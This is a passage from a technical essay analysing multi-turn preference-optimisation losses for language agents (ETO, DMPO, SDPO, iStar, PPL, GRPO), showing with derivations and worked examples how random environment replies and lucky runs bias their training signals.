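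The derivation is the one-turn DPO derivation with a complete run in place of the answer. Song and colleagues write a run's probability as the product of the agent's turn probabilities and leave out the environment's. If transitions are deterministic, these products sum to one over all possible runs. In the parcel dialogue, they sum to 1.5 under the reference policy, because the customer can reply to the question about the neighbour in two ways and each reply starts a branch that counts in full. Including the environment's probabilities would make the sum one, but the formula for the optimum would then give the tilted trajectory distribution.

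Song and colleagues define the next state as a function of the current state and the action, so their setting formally excludes random transitions. Under that assumption the derivation works, and ETO's loss is the same as M-DPO's.

### DMPO replaces the penalty on choices with a penalty on visits

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that ETO's loss suits only single-turn problems. With a penalty on the policy, the optimal policy has a separate normaliser, $Z(s)$, for each history. Two runs pass through different histories, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the normalisers can't cancel. They designed their loss, DMPO, to solve this problem.

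The problem is smaller than they suggest. The logarithm of each normaliser is a soft value divided by $\beta$, and in a deterministic environment the soft values telescope, even if the runs differ in length. If later rewards and penalties are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per turn, the sum still telescopes, and turn $h$ gets the weight $\gamma^{h-1}$.

DMPO takes another route, through the state-action occupancy measure. Imagine stopping a run at a random turn, with earlier turns more likely, and recording the history and the model's action there. The occupancy measure is the distribution of these records:

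$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1} \Pr(s_h = s,\, a_h = a \mid \pi).$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front makes the probabilities add up to one. Shi and colleagues then replace the penalty on the policy with a penalty on occupancy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}).$$

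This has the same form as the one-turn problem, with history-action pairs in place of answers, so they write down the same kind of solution:

$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ is now the same for every history. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (d^*/d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}) + \beta \log Z$ at each turn. A run's discounted total reward therefore contains $\beta \log Z$ multiplied by $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}$, a sum that depends on the run's length $H$. Shi and colleagues divide each run's total by this sum inside the Bradley-Terry formula so that the term cancels even when the runs differ in length.

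The occupancy measure involves the environment's unknown probabilities, but these cancel in the ratio between the trained and reference policies. The remaining ratio at turn $h$ is the product of the policy ratios from the first turn up to $h$. (The printed formula stops one turn too early, but the published weights require the full product.)

### The weights for a five-turn run

An early turn appears in the ratio for its own history and again in the ratio for every later one. Adding up these appearances with their discounts gives turn $h$ the weight

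$$\phi(h,H) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^H} \sum_{k=h}^{H} \gamma^{k-1} = \frac{\gamma^{h-1} - \gamma^H}{1 - \gamma^H}.$$

DMPO is the M-DPO loss with each log-ratio multiplied by this weight. For five turns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the denominator is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$, and the second turn's weight is $(0.9 - 0.59)/0.41 \approx 0.76$. Other choices give the following weights.

| Weighting | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
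|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DMPO, $\gamma$ close to 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary discount, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| M-DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even with almost no discount ($\gamma$ close to 1), DMPO gives the last of five turns only a fifth of the first turn's weight, and with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$ it counts only the first turn.

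### No policy can produce the reweighted visits

The formula for $d^*$ is the weak step because it reweights each history-action pair separately, as if a policy could visit any combination of histories at any frequency. But an agent can only reach a history by first taking the action that leads to it, and the environment determines how often each observation follows that action.

The safe/risky example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the model sees the outcome, writes a fixed closing message, and then receives the reward of 2, 5 or 0. Let $\beta = 1$, and let $\gamma$ be so close to 1 that both turns count equally.

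| History and action | Reference occupancy | Reweighted occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, safe | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| First turn, risky | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Closing message after the safe action | 0.250 | 0.185 |
| Closing message after a success | 0.050 | 0.744 |
| Closing message after a failure | 0.200 | 0.020 |

Every run has one first turn and one closing message, so each must make up half of the total. In the reweighted column, first turns make up only 5%. This error would also occur in a deterministic environment where the reward arrives at the end, so chance does not cause it.

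The other error is the same as tilting the dynamics. Among the closing messages that follow the risky action, 97% come after a success, although the gamble succeeds only 20% of the time. The column also doesn't match any single policy, because its first turns imply that the model takes the risk 50% of the time, while its closing messages imply 80%, the rate under the tilted trajectory distribution.

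Shi and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Each new history combines the old history, the action and the observation, which restricts how histories can follow one another, so the formula's optimum may be unattainable. They conclude that in dynamic multi-turn environments "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective", and call DMPO a good approximation. Their conclusion fairly describes DMPO, but it is too pessimistic as a general claim, since squared-error losses with numerical rewards can average over random replies correctly.

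They also say that DMPO is exact in many cases, without listing them. One such case follows from a different derivation, which doesn't appear in their paper. Only one path leads to each history, because a history contains everything that came before it. For runs of a fixed length, the occupancy penalty is therefore a weighted sum of the usual penalties:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \phi(h,H)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h))\big].$$

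The soft value recursion handles this if the penalty strength at turn $h$ is $\beta\phi(h,H)$ instead of $\beta$. Write $\bar r(\tau)$ for the run's discounted average reward, and $V$ and $C$ for the soft value and environment residual under this penalty. Summing over the turns of the true optimal policy gives

$$\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \phi(h,H) \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = \bar r(\tau) - V(s_1) - C(\tau).$$

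DMPO is therefore the correct loss for its own objective in a deterministic environment if all runs have the same length and the judge compares discounted average rewards. With random replies, the residual remains, as it does in M-DPO.

Discounting doesn't remove this error. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 10 or −1, with the fixed closing message added, the first turn has weight 1 at every discount and the closing message has a log-ratio of zero. DMPO therefore learns the same log-odds as M-DPO from the same verdicts, −0.34, while the value based on average utilities is 1.2.

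The equation for the occupancy penalty also weakens an argument that Shi and colleagues make for DMPO. An agent trained to imitate experts can make a small mistake, reach a situation missing from its training data and then make worse mistakes. They say an occupancy penalty would guide the agent back to the expert's path. That makes sense for a robot, which can return to an earlier position, but a language agent can never return to the expert's history because its own history still contains the mistake. The occupancy penalty then only changes how much each turn's ordinary penalty counts.

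### Length normalisation changes the judge

Dividing by length also changes the preferences DMPO assumes the judge has. Suppose the only reward is 1 for success on the last turn, and $\gamma = 0.9$. After normalisation, success contributes 0.47 in a two-turn run and 0.16 in a five-turn run. A judge who cares only about success would rate the two runs equally, but DMPO's formula gives the shorter one a 58% chance of winning.

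Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) seem right to object, in *SDPO*, that Shi and colleagues never justify this step. But their claim that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the reward sum, seems mistaken. The first discount cancels in the occupancy ratio, and the second is an assumption about how much the judge values later rewards.

DMPO's total weight still grows with length, from 1.47 for two turns to 2.79 for five at $\gamma = 0.9$. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) reports that this causes trouble when winning and losing dialogues consistently differ in length. In one part of its data, the correct response is to decline a tool call in one turn, while the losing dialogue continues and so has more total weight. The paper divides each turn's weight by the sum of the weights in its run, so that every run has a total weight of 1. This removes the imbalance but departs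 from DMPO's derivation, because $\beta \log Z$ would again be divided by a different amount in each run.

Reinforcement learning on fresh runs involves a similar choice. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) describes AsyncWebRL, which deliberately gives longer runs more total weight so that long failures have a stronger effect and the agent learns to stop sooner. The right weight for a long run therefore depends partly on what behaviour the developer wants, and can't be derived from the algebra alone.

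### DMPO on shopping, science and household tasks

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three text environments that Song and colleagues had used for ETO. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop and receives a score for how well its purchase matches the instructions. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary experiments and earns credit for subgoals. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks that are graded only as pass or fail. Expert runs average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld.

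The expert's run is always the winner. In the "noisy" setting, the losing runs include some with repeated actions or meaningless words, which the researchers remove in the "clean" setting. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. "Seen" test tasks resemble the training tasks, and "unseen" ones don't.

| Setting and starting model | Loss or method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen / unseen | ALFWorld, seen / unseen |
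|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, Llama-2-7B | DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 / 0.576 | 0.474 / 0.540 |
| Noisy, Llama-2-7B | DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 / 0.584 | 0.433 / 0.550 |
| Noisy, Mistral-7B | DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 / 0.629 | 0.745 / 0.883 |
| Noisy, Mistral-7B | DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 / 0.651 | 0.742 / 0.888 |
| Clean, Llama-2-7B | Imitation only | 0.631 | 0.568 / 0.560 | – |
| Clean, Llama-2-7B | ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 / 0.611 | – |
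| Clean, Llama-2-7B | DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 / 0.617 | – |

DMPO scores higher in eight of the ten noisy comparisons, but mostly by small margins. In the clean setting, its lead over ETO is clear on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, but on WebShop it is no larger than the variation between random seeds. The ScienceWorld lead depends on comparing DMPO with a rerun of ETO. Song and colleagues had reported ETO scores of 0.738 and 0.650 on ScienceWorld with the same base model, higher than either method scores here. Their imitation-only agent also scored much higher on the seen tasks, 0.674 against 0.568, so the two papers' agents started from different levels.

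The most informative result is that DPO's performance fell quickly as the losing runs became longer, while DMPO's held up. On WebShop, a small $\gamma$ worked best with noisy runs and a larger one with clean runs. DMPO thus seems to help by giving less weight to the late turns of failed runs, where an agent may be repeating itself. This practical benefit doesn't depend on the occupancy argument.

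The experiments provide little evidence about random replies. Both papers define the next state as a function of the current state and the action. Each task in these simulators appears to have a fixed catalogue or room layout, so repeating the same commands should normally give the same observations, although neither paper reports a replay test. The agent can't see the whole catalogue or layout in advance, but both runs in a pair share it, so neither can win by getting a better one.

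Such conditions are common. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes deterministic transitions, using text adventure games as its example. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that deterministic environments cover most practical tasks with automatically checked rewards, such as mathematics and code with fixed tests. That may well be true of those tasks, but it doesn't apply to agents that talk to people.

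*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work in a computer terminal, pairing a higher-scoring run with a lower-scoring one from the same environment. It repeats the argument that ordinary DPO ignores changing states, and it uses the same weights as DMPO.

### SDPO compares segments of a conversation

Kong and colleagues used SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two language models play characters with private goals. For instance, one character wants to go camping and the other would rather stay in the city. They point out that if two conversations both start from scratch, one may score higher because the agent's partner behaved differently. Training would then credit the agent for its partner's cooperation.

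Their method, SDPO, builds each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a conversation that scored below 7 out of 10 on the agent's goal and picks out a message that the agent could have improved.
2. The agent and its partner continue five times from just before that message. The best continuation becomes the winner if it beats the original.
3. GPT-4o selects the part of the winner that made the difference, and the researchers take a segment of equal length from the original.

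The loss then uses only the agent's messages within the two segments. In 89% of pairs, each segment has three messages, two from the agent with one reply between them. Because the two segments share the same history, they can't differ through random replies before the branch. The partner's replies after the branch are still random, since it samples them at a temperature of 0.7.

Choosing the best of five continuations also selects for luck. Suppose the agent's new message is no better than the old one, and the partner gives in one time in five either way. At least one of the five continuations then succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$, so in most such cases SDPO would train the agent to prefer its new message because of the partner's reply. Shortening the segment wouldn't prevent this, because the score still reflects the whole conversation.

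The derivation doesn't state that transitions are deterministic, and Kong and colleagues even describe the partner's messages as draws from an unknown distribution. They adopt DMPO's formula for the optimal occupancy, with the same flaw, and use equal-length segments so that $Z$ cancels without length normalisation. But their final loss doesn't follow from that formula. The occupancy ratio at the agent's second message includes the first message's ratio, so in a segment with two agent messages, the first should have a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, but the published loss weights them equally.

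The telescoping argument provides a better justification. If a segment runs from the agent's turn $m$ to its turn $n$ and the final reward comes later, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta \sum_{h=m}^{n} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = Q(s_n, a_n) - V(s_m) - \sum_{h=m}^{n-1} \Big(V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V(s_{h+1})\big]\Big).$$

The value $V(s_m)$ cancels because both segments branch from the same history, whatever their lengths. The last sum is zero if the partner's replies are deterministic. SDPO's guarantee requires this, and it also requires the final score to match the value of the conversation at the end of the segment. Without that match, the loss is only approximate even when replies are deterministic. A match is plausible if only pleasantries follow the segment, but much less so if the hard bargaining is still to come.

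In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was first trained to imitate conversations by GPT-4-turbo and then trained on preferences. The scores, out of 10, measure how well the agent achieved its goal.

| Training | Talking to itself | Talking to GPT-4o | Talking to GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| DPO on one message | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |
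| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |

The scores come from a single test, so small gaps mean little. ETO and DMPO are practically tied, which suggests that DMPO's weights offer no advantage in open conversation. The comparison between SDPO and single-message DPO is cleaner because both use the same pairs, with the same chance variation, so SDPO's lead there must come from training on a longer segment.

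With five attempts, starting from scratch produced winners with a higher average score (8.78) than branching did (8.62), yet ETO and DMPO trained worse agents from them. This result fits the concern about partners, since some of the higher scores may have come from easier conversations. It also fits Kong and colleagues' other explanation, that whole conversations include many irrelevant messages.

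Training on segments of unequal length gave worse results. Training collapsed when the losing segment had three messages and the winning segment had one, or when they had five and three. Kong and colleagues attribute the poor results to the remaining $Z$. But training with five winning messages and three losing ones still produced a usable agent, which scored 8.07 in self-chat. Training may have collapsed because the loss lowered the probability of more text than it raised, a problem that wouldn't depend on $Z$.

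### iStar turns preferences into step rewards

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use a multi-turn DPO loss to train a second model, which then supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. Their method, iStar, repeats a cycle. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and a checker or judge labels the runs as positive or negative. The second model, $\pi_\phi$, trains on pairs of these runs, with the agent's previous version $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ as the reference. Each turn then receives the step reward

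$$r_\phi(s_h, a_h) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)}.$$

The agent's update combines the run's final reward, standardised against other attempts at the same task, with the step reward, standardised against all the step rewards in those attempts. Standardising here means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues say that iStar's loss is guaranteed to learn a step-by-step reward function from preferences between runs. For the proof, they cite *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024), which studies single answers token by token. The environment residual appears explicitly in that proof, but Zhong and colleagues set it to zero because transitions are deterministic in ordinary text generation. They leave random transitions to an appendix. iStar's guarantee also depends on setting the residual to zero, but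 Liu and colleagues apply iStar to SOTOPIA, where another language model writes the replies. They exclude the environment's tokens from the loss, but this doesn't remove the residual.

The form of the step reward is sound even with random replies, because the true optimal policy's log-ratio at each turn equals $Q - V$, which already averages over replies. However, the log-ratio is learned from whole runs whose labels depend partly on luck. In SOTOPIA, a run is positive if its goal score exceeds 6. A strategy that always scores 6 would never produce a positive run, while one that scores 7 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise sometimes would. The step rewards could then favour the riskier strategy, although the final-reward signal would favour the one that always scores 6.

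Liu and colleagues report success rates of 86.5% on WebShop and 91.7% on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 77.4% and 86.3% for the same reinforcement learning method without step rewards. Each move in Sokoban has a fixed result, so the guarantee's assumption about transitions holds there. The gain is good evidence that the step rewards help.

The evidence from conversation is weaker. The paper claims improvements of up to 14% in self-chat and 48% with GPT-4o on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, but these are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale. The self-chat score rose from 7.92 to 8.06, or about 2%, and the GPT-4o score rose from 6.68 to 7.16, or about 7%. The self-chat gain is about the size of the variation between seeds, while the GPT-4o gain is clearly larger than that.

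The same paper also tested multi-turn DPO as the agent's only training after imitation. These are self-chat scores with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn DPO on fixed data | 6.40 | 8.29 |
| Multi-turn DPO on fresh runs | 6.68 | 8.46 |
| Reinforcement learning on final rewards (GRPO) | 7.92 | 9.12 |
| The same with iStar's step rewards | 8.06 | 9.20 |

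Reinforcement learning did far better than DPO, even when DPO used fresh runs. Song and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. On ALFWorld's seen tasks, ETO scored 68.6, while PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, scored only 22.1. They blamed unstable training. Better algorithms and models may explain the difference as much as random replies do. Still, the newer result weakens the case for using a direct loss alone in conversation.

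iStar also departs from the theory by leaving the KL penalty out of the agent's update, so the agent isn't trained towards the KL-regularised optimum that the DPO derivation describes. Adding a KL penalty lowered WebShop success from 89.1% to 82.8% in a single-seed test.

### Comparing actions at one history

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) explicitly states that assuming deterministic transitions is reasonable for text completion but not when user replies and tool outputs are involved. It treats randomness as entering at the end of each turn. It studies log-ratio rewards as a way to score an agent's steps at inference time, so it doesn't offer a corrected training loss.

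*Agentic-DPO* (2026) instead compares an expert's action with the current model's proposals at each history in the expert's run. The method discards proposals that it can't parse or that amount to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with the arguments in a different order. It then applies DPO to the expert's action and a remaining proposal, and adjusts $\beta$ for the number of tokens so that long actions don't dominate.

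Both actions share the same history, and no later reply affects which one is preferred. The derivation also works with random transitions, since choosing one action is a one-turn problem with $Q$ as the utility. But the method assumes that the expert's action has the higher $Q$. If developers keep only expert runs that succeeded, some of those actions may be risky choices that succeeded by luck, and the loss will train the model to repeat them.

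## Telling a good policy from a lucky run

A judge comparing an expert's lucky run with another run could prefer the one that ended better or the one with better decisions. If replies are random, these can be different runs, so a training method has to assume which criterion the judge used.

### Outcomes, prospects and decisions

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compare three models of what a judge responds to. Write $r_h$ for the reward after turn $h$. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the best achievable average rewards from a history, and from a history plus an action, with an ordinary maximum over actions and no KL penalty. For a stretch of dialogue that covers turns 1 to $n$, the models use these quantities:

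$$\text{return} = \sum_{h=1}^{n} r_h,$$

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_{h=1}^{n} r_h + V^*(s_{n+1}) - V^*(s_1),$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{h=1}^{n} \big(V^*(s_h) - Q^*(s_h, a_h)\big).$$

Return is the sum of the rewards collected so far. Change in expected return also counts how promising the situation is at the end, compared with the start. Regret adds up how far each action fell short of the best one available at the time, so lower is better. Each model puts the difference between two runs' scores into the logistic function to get the probability that the judge prefers one of them.

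Subtracting the formulas shows how the last two are related:

$$\text{change in expected return} = -\,\text{regret} + \sum_{h=1}^{n} \big(r_h + V^*(s_{h+1}) - Q^*(s_h, a_h)\big).$$

The final sum is the environment residual again, computed with ordinary values. It is zero when transitions are deterministic.

To see the disagreement, suppose a customer's parcel is missing and the model can choose a safe or a risky response. In dialogue A, it makes the safe choice and offers a voucher, for a reward of 2. In dialogue B, it makes the risky choice and asks the courier to trace the parcel. The courier finds it, for a reward of 5, but a failed trace would have earned 0. The reward arrives with the closing message, when the model has nothing left to decide.

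If a trace always succeeds, B contains the best decision, and A has a regret of $5 - 2 = 3$. If a trace succeeds only one time in five, it is worth 1 on average, so the voucher is the best decision. B then has a regret of $2 - 1 = 1$, even though this particular trace worked. The table gives the probability that a judge prefers B.

| What the judge sees | Return | Change in expected return | Regret |
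|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dialogues, trace always succeeds | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Whole dialogues, trace succeeds one time in five | 95% | 95% | 27% |
| Dialogues cut before the closing message, trace always succeeds | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Dialogues cut before the closing message, trace succeeds one time in five | 50% | 95% | 27% |

For two whole dialogues with the same opening, the return, regret and change-in-expected-return models all agree if transitions are deterministic. If replies are random, regret differs from the other two. If the dialogues are also cut short, return differs from change in expected return as well, because neither dialogue has earned any reward yet.

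These models matter for DPO because the log-ratio reward of each turn, $Q - V$, is negative regret with soft values. If judges labelled runs by this regret, the labels would not depend on the environment residual, and the multi-turn DPO loss would be correct even with random replies. In the earlier 10/−1 example, such a judge would prefer the gamble in 77% of mixed pairs, whether or not it succeeded, and DPO would learn the correct log-odds of 1.2 instead of −0.34.

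But such a judge has to know how likely each outcome was. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that in a random setting a reward function ranks distributions over runs by their average return, as well as ranking single runs. In their driving example, arriving safely is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and crashing is worth −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is better than staying parked. Above one crash in six, staying parked would be better, but a recording of a safe arrival would look the same at either crash rate. An automatic checker that reads only the final answer or the final state of a database has no access to these probabilities either, so it labels each run by its return.

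### Asking people about the decision

People can judge decisions if they understand the task, and the wording of the question might encourage them to do so. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a grid. Each move costs fuel, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the game. Subjects learned the rules and rewards by driving the vehicle themselves, then compared pairs of short paths.

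In the random version, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel chosen uniformly at random. Entering a tunnel is a good bet when the vehicle is far from the destination, but when it is close, it would probably end up further away. A good decision can therefore lead to a bad position, and a bad decision to a good one, which is why regret differs from change in expected return.

The experiment had three groups of ten subjects, and each subject labelled 50 pairs. Only the question differed:

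- The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
- The question meant to encourage judgments by regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"
- The question meant to encourage judgments by change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then measured how well each preference model, given the true rewards, predicted the labels. Each new question improved the fit of the model it targeted, but the effects were small and not statistically significant. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" unintentionally moved their labels towards the regret model, and this was the only significant effect (p < 0.05).

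The phrase "to start with" may make people imagine standing at the tunnel entrance, before they know where they will come out, which is the viewpoint of regret. But the evidence is thin. Two questions and two preference models make four comparisons, so one result below 0.05 is not very surprising. The test also compares individual labels, although each set of 50 came from one person. And the wording about decision-making did not help consistently, since a noise-free version of the regret model matched those labels slightly less often than the control group's.

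Reward functions trained on labels from the "to start with" question, using the change-in-expected-return model, led to near-optimal driving more often than those trained on the control labels. Labels from the decision-making question, used with the regret model, did better than the control labels only in larger datasets.

Training the subjects worked much better than rewording the question, at least on a board without tunnels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate either the return or the best final score still possible from the end of the path, and to choose by that number. Both lessons strongly changed the labels (p < 0.01). On a seven-point scale, people's agreement with the rule averaged 4.2 for return and 6.3 for the best possible final score. This suggests that people naturally look beyond the rewards along the path. The experiment can't show whether they discount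 luck, because the board had no randomness, which makes regret and change in expected return the same.

The paper suggests collecting both return-based and regret-based labels. In a lottery, return-based labels would show that winning is better than losing, and regret-based labels would show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A developer could use the return-based labels to learn what people value and the regret-based labels to learn which choices are sensible given the odds.

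### Recording which policy produced each run

Even a regret-based label can mislead if the method is wrong about which policy produced the run. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) criticises Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), an earlier method that scores each action by $Q - V$ under the optimal policy. This score assumes that the optimal policy also makes every later choice, but recorded runs often come from weaker policies. In the parcel dialogue, a weak model might ask about the neighbour, learn that she has the parcel, and then send a replacement anyway. The result is poor even though the question was sensible. If we assume every run came from one optimal policy, we can explain such results only as bad luck. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch.

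Their method, PPL, attaches to each run a record of the policy $\pi$ that produced it, known as the behaviour policy. It then replaces the optimal $Q$ with $Q^\pi$, the value of an action if $\pi$ makes the later choices. The difference between the two has a simple form:

$$Q(s_h,a_h) - Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) = \beta\, \bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s_h, a_h),$$

$$\bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*; s_h, a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\sum_{k > h} \gamma^{k-h}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_k) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\Big].$$

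The shortfall is thus the divergence between the behaviour policy and the optimal policy, averaged over everything that might happen after the action. In the parcel dialogue, asking about the neighbour has a soft Q of 0.82, but its value is only 0.625 if the uniform reference policy makes the last choice. The reference policy's divergence from the optimal policy is 0.43 if the neighbour has the parcel and 0.12 if she doesn't. The weighted average is $\tfrac14 \times 0.43 + \tfrac34 \times 0.12 \approx 0.20$, which matches the difference between the two values.

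Substituting this into negative regret, $Q^\pi - V$, gives each run the score

$$F_\theta(\tau, \pi) = \beta \sum_{h} \Big[\log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h) - \bar D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta; s_h, a_h)\Big],$$

and the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma\big(F_\theta(\tau^w, \pi^w) - F_\theta(\tau^l, \pi^l)\big)$, where $\pi^w$ and $\pi^l$ are the policies behind the winning and losing runs. (No reference policy appears because Cho and colleagues reward entropy instead of penalising divergence from a reference.) Training makes the winner's actions more probable, as in DPO. It also pulls the trained policy towards the policy behind the winner and pushes it away from the policy behind the loser.

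Computing $\bar D$ exactly would require many fresh continuations from every step. Cho and colleagues instead use only the recorded run and average over its next $L$ steps. The formula is valid for random transitions because it takes an expectation over the environment's responses, but this estimate replaces that expectation with a single sample.

This shortcut also reduces the role of the policy record. In the main text's version, the divergence at each later step becomes $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the recorded action. The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so the record contributes only a fixed margin to each comparison. The second term gives later actions extra weight. The version in the paper's appendix uses the full divergence at each recorded history, so the record matters more there.

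The record also can't be used to tell whether a run was lucky. If the same policy requests two traces and only one succeeds, both runs have the same record. PPL can keep a method from treating poor behaviour as bad luck, but when labels follow outcomes, the method can still credit a lucky run as good behaviour.

The experiments used six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as opening a drawer. The data came either from policies with about 50% success or from a mixture that also included policies with 20% success. A trained critic, rather than a human, labelled 64-step segments by estimated regret. In the "dense" data, the critic compared every pair of segments, and in the "sparse" data, each segment appeared in only one comparison. The table shows the reported success rates averaged over the six tasks. The method P-IQL also learns a reward function and value functions.

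| Data | Imitating preferred segments | CPL | P-IQL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% policies, dense | 58.4% | 50.9% | 62.7% | 68.2% |
| 50% policies, sparse | 55.4% | 51.1% | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| Mixed policies, dense | 42.7% | 34.1% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44.0% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 66.2% |

PPL beats CPL by a wide margin, but CPL is a weak comparison here because it does worse than plain imitation. On the data published with CPL, the two methods are nearly tied, at about 65% and 64% on the dense set and 63% and 62% on the sparse one. Unlike the runs in that data, Cho and colleagues' runs were not cut off after success, and their labels may be noisier. Some of PPL's advantage may come from handling such data better.

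A more direct test replaced the true policy records with the assumption that each run came from a policy certain to take the recorded actions. This reduced performance only slightly when the data came from similar policies, but considerably more when the policies were mixed, which supports the central claim about recording policies. However, the paper describes no random events in the simulated physics, so the tests provide little evidence about separating skill from chance.

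Cho and colleagues tested only robot control, but the record would be easy to keep for language models, since a developer can log which version of the model wrote each run and with what probabilities. Xiong and colleagues' mathematics data, for example, mixed runs from the current model and the previous one.

### Scoring a group of runs against its own average

Much current training of language-model agents uses numerical rewards and fresh runs instead of stored comparisons. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes $G$ attempts at the same prompt, and the trainer scores each one against the others. In the simplest form, a run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and the estimated gradient is

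$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - \bar R)\, S_i, \qquad S_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$, and $S_i$ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make its own tokens in that run more probable.

If the trainer only subtracts the average, the effects of luck cancel out over many groups. In the safe/risky example, when both actions are equally likely, the average update lowers the log-odds of the risky action in proportion to the difference in average utility, $1 - 2 = -1$.

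Dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, can reverse the average update. In the earlier example of a gamble worth 10 or −1, with groups of eight and a model that gambles half the time, subtracting the group average pushes the model towards the gamble, which is the better action. Dividing by the standard deviation as well pushes the model away from the gamble on average, because groups in which every gamble loses have a small spread, so the division magnifies their small losses. The result resembles DPO's error on the same choice, even though the trainer had the exact numerical rewards.

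### The luck share

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, asks how much of the difference between runs in a group comes from the environment. Let $\omega$ stand for all of the environment's random draws in a run, such as which tool calls will fail. Sakib calls this the schedule. For a fixed prompt and policy, the variance of the reward splits as it did in the replay test, but here for the whole schedule at once:

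$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid \omega)\big]}_{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{env}} + \sigma^2_{\mathrm{pol}}}.$$

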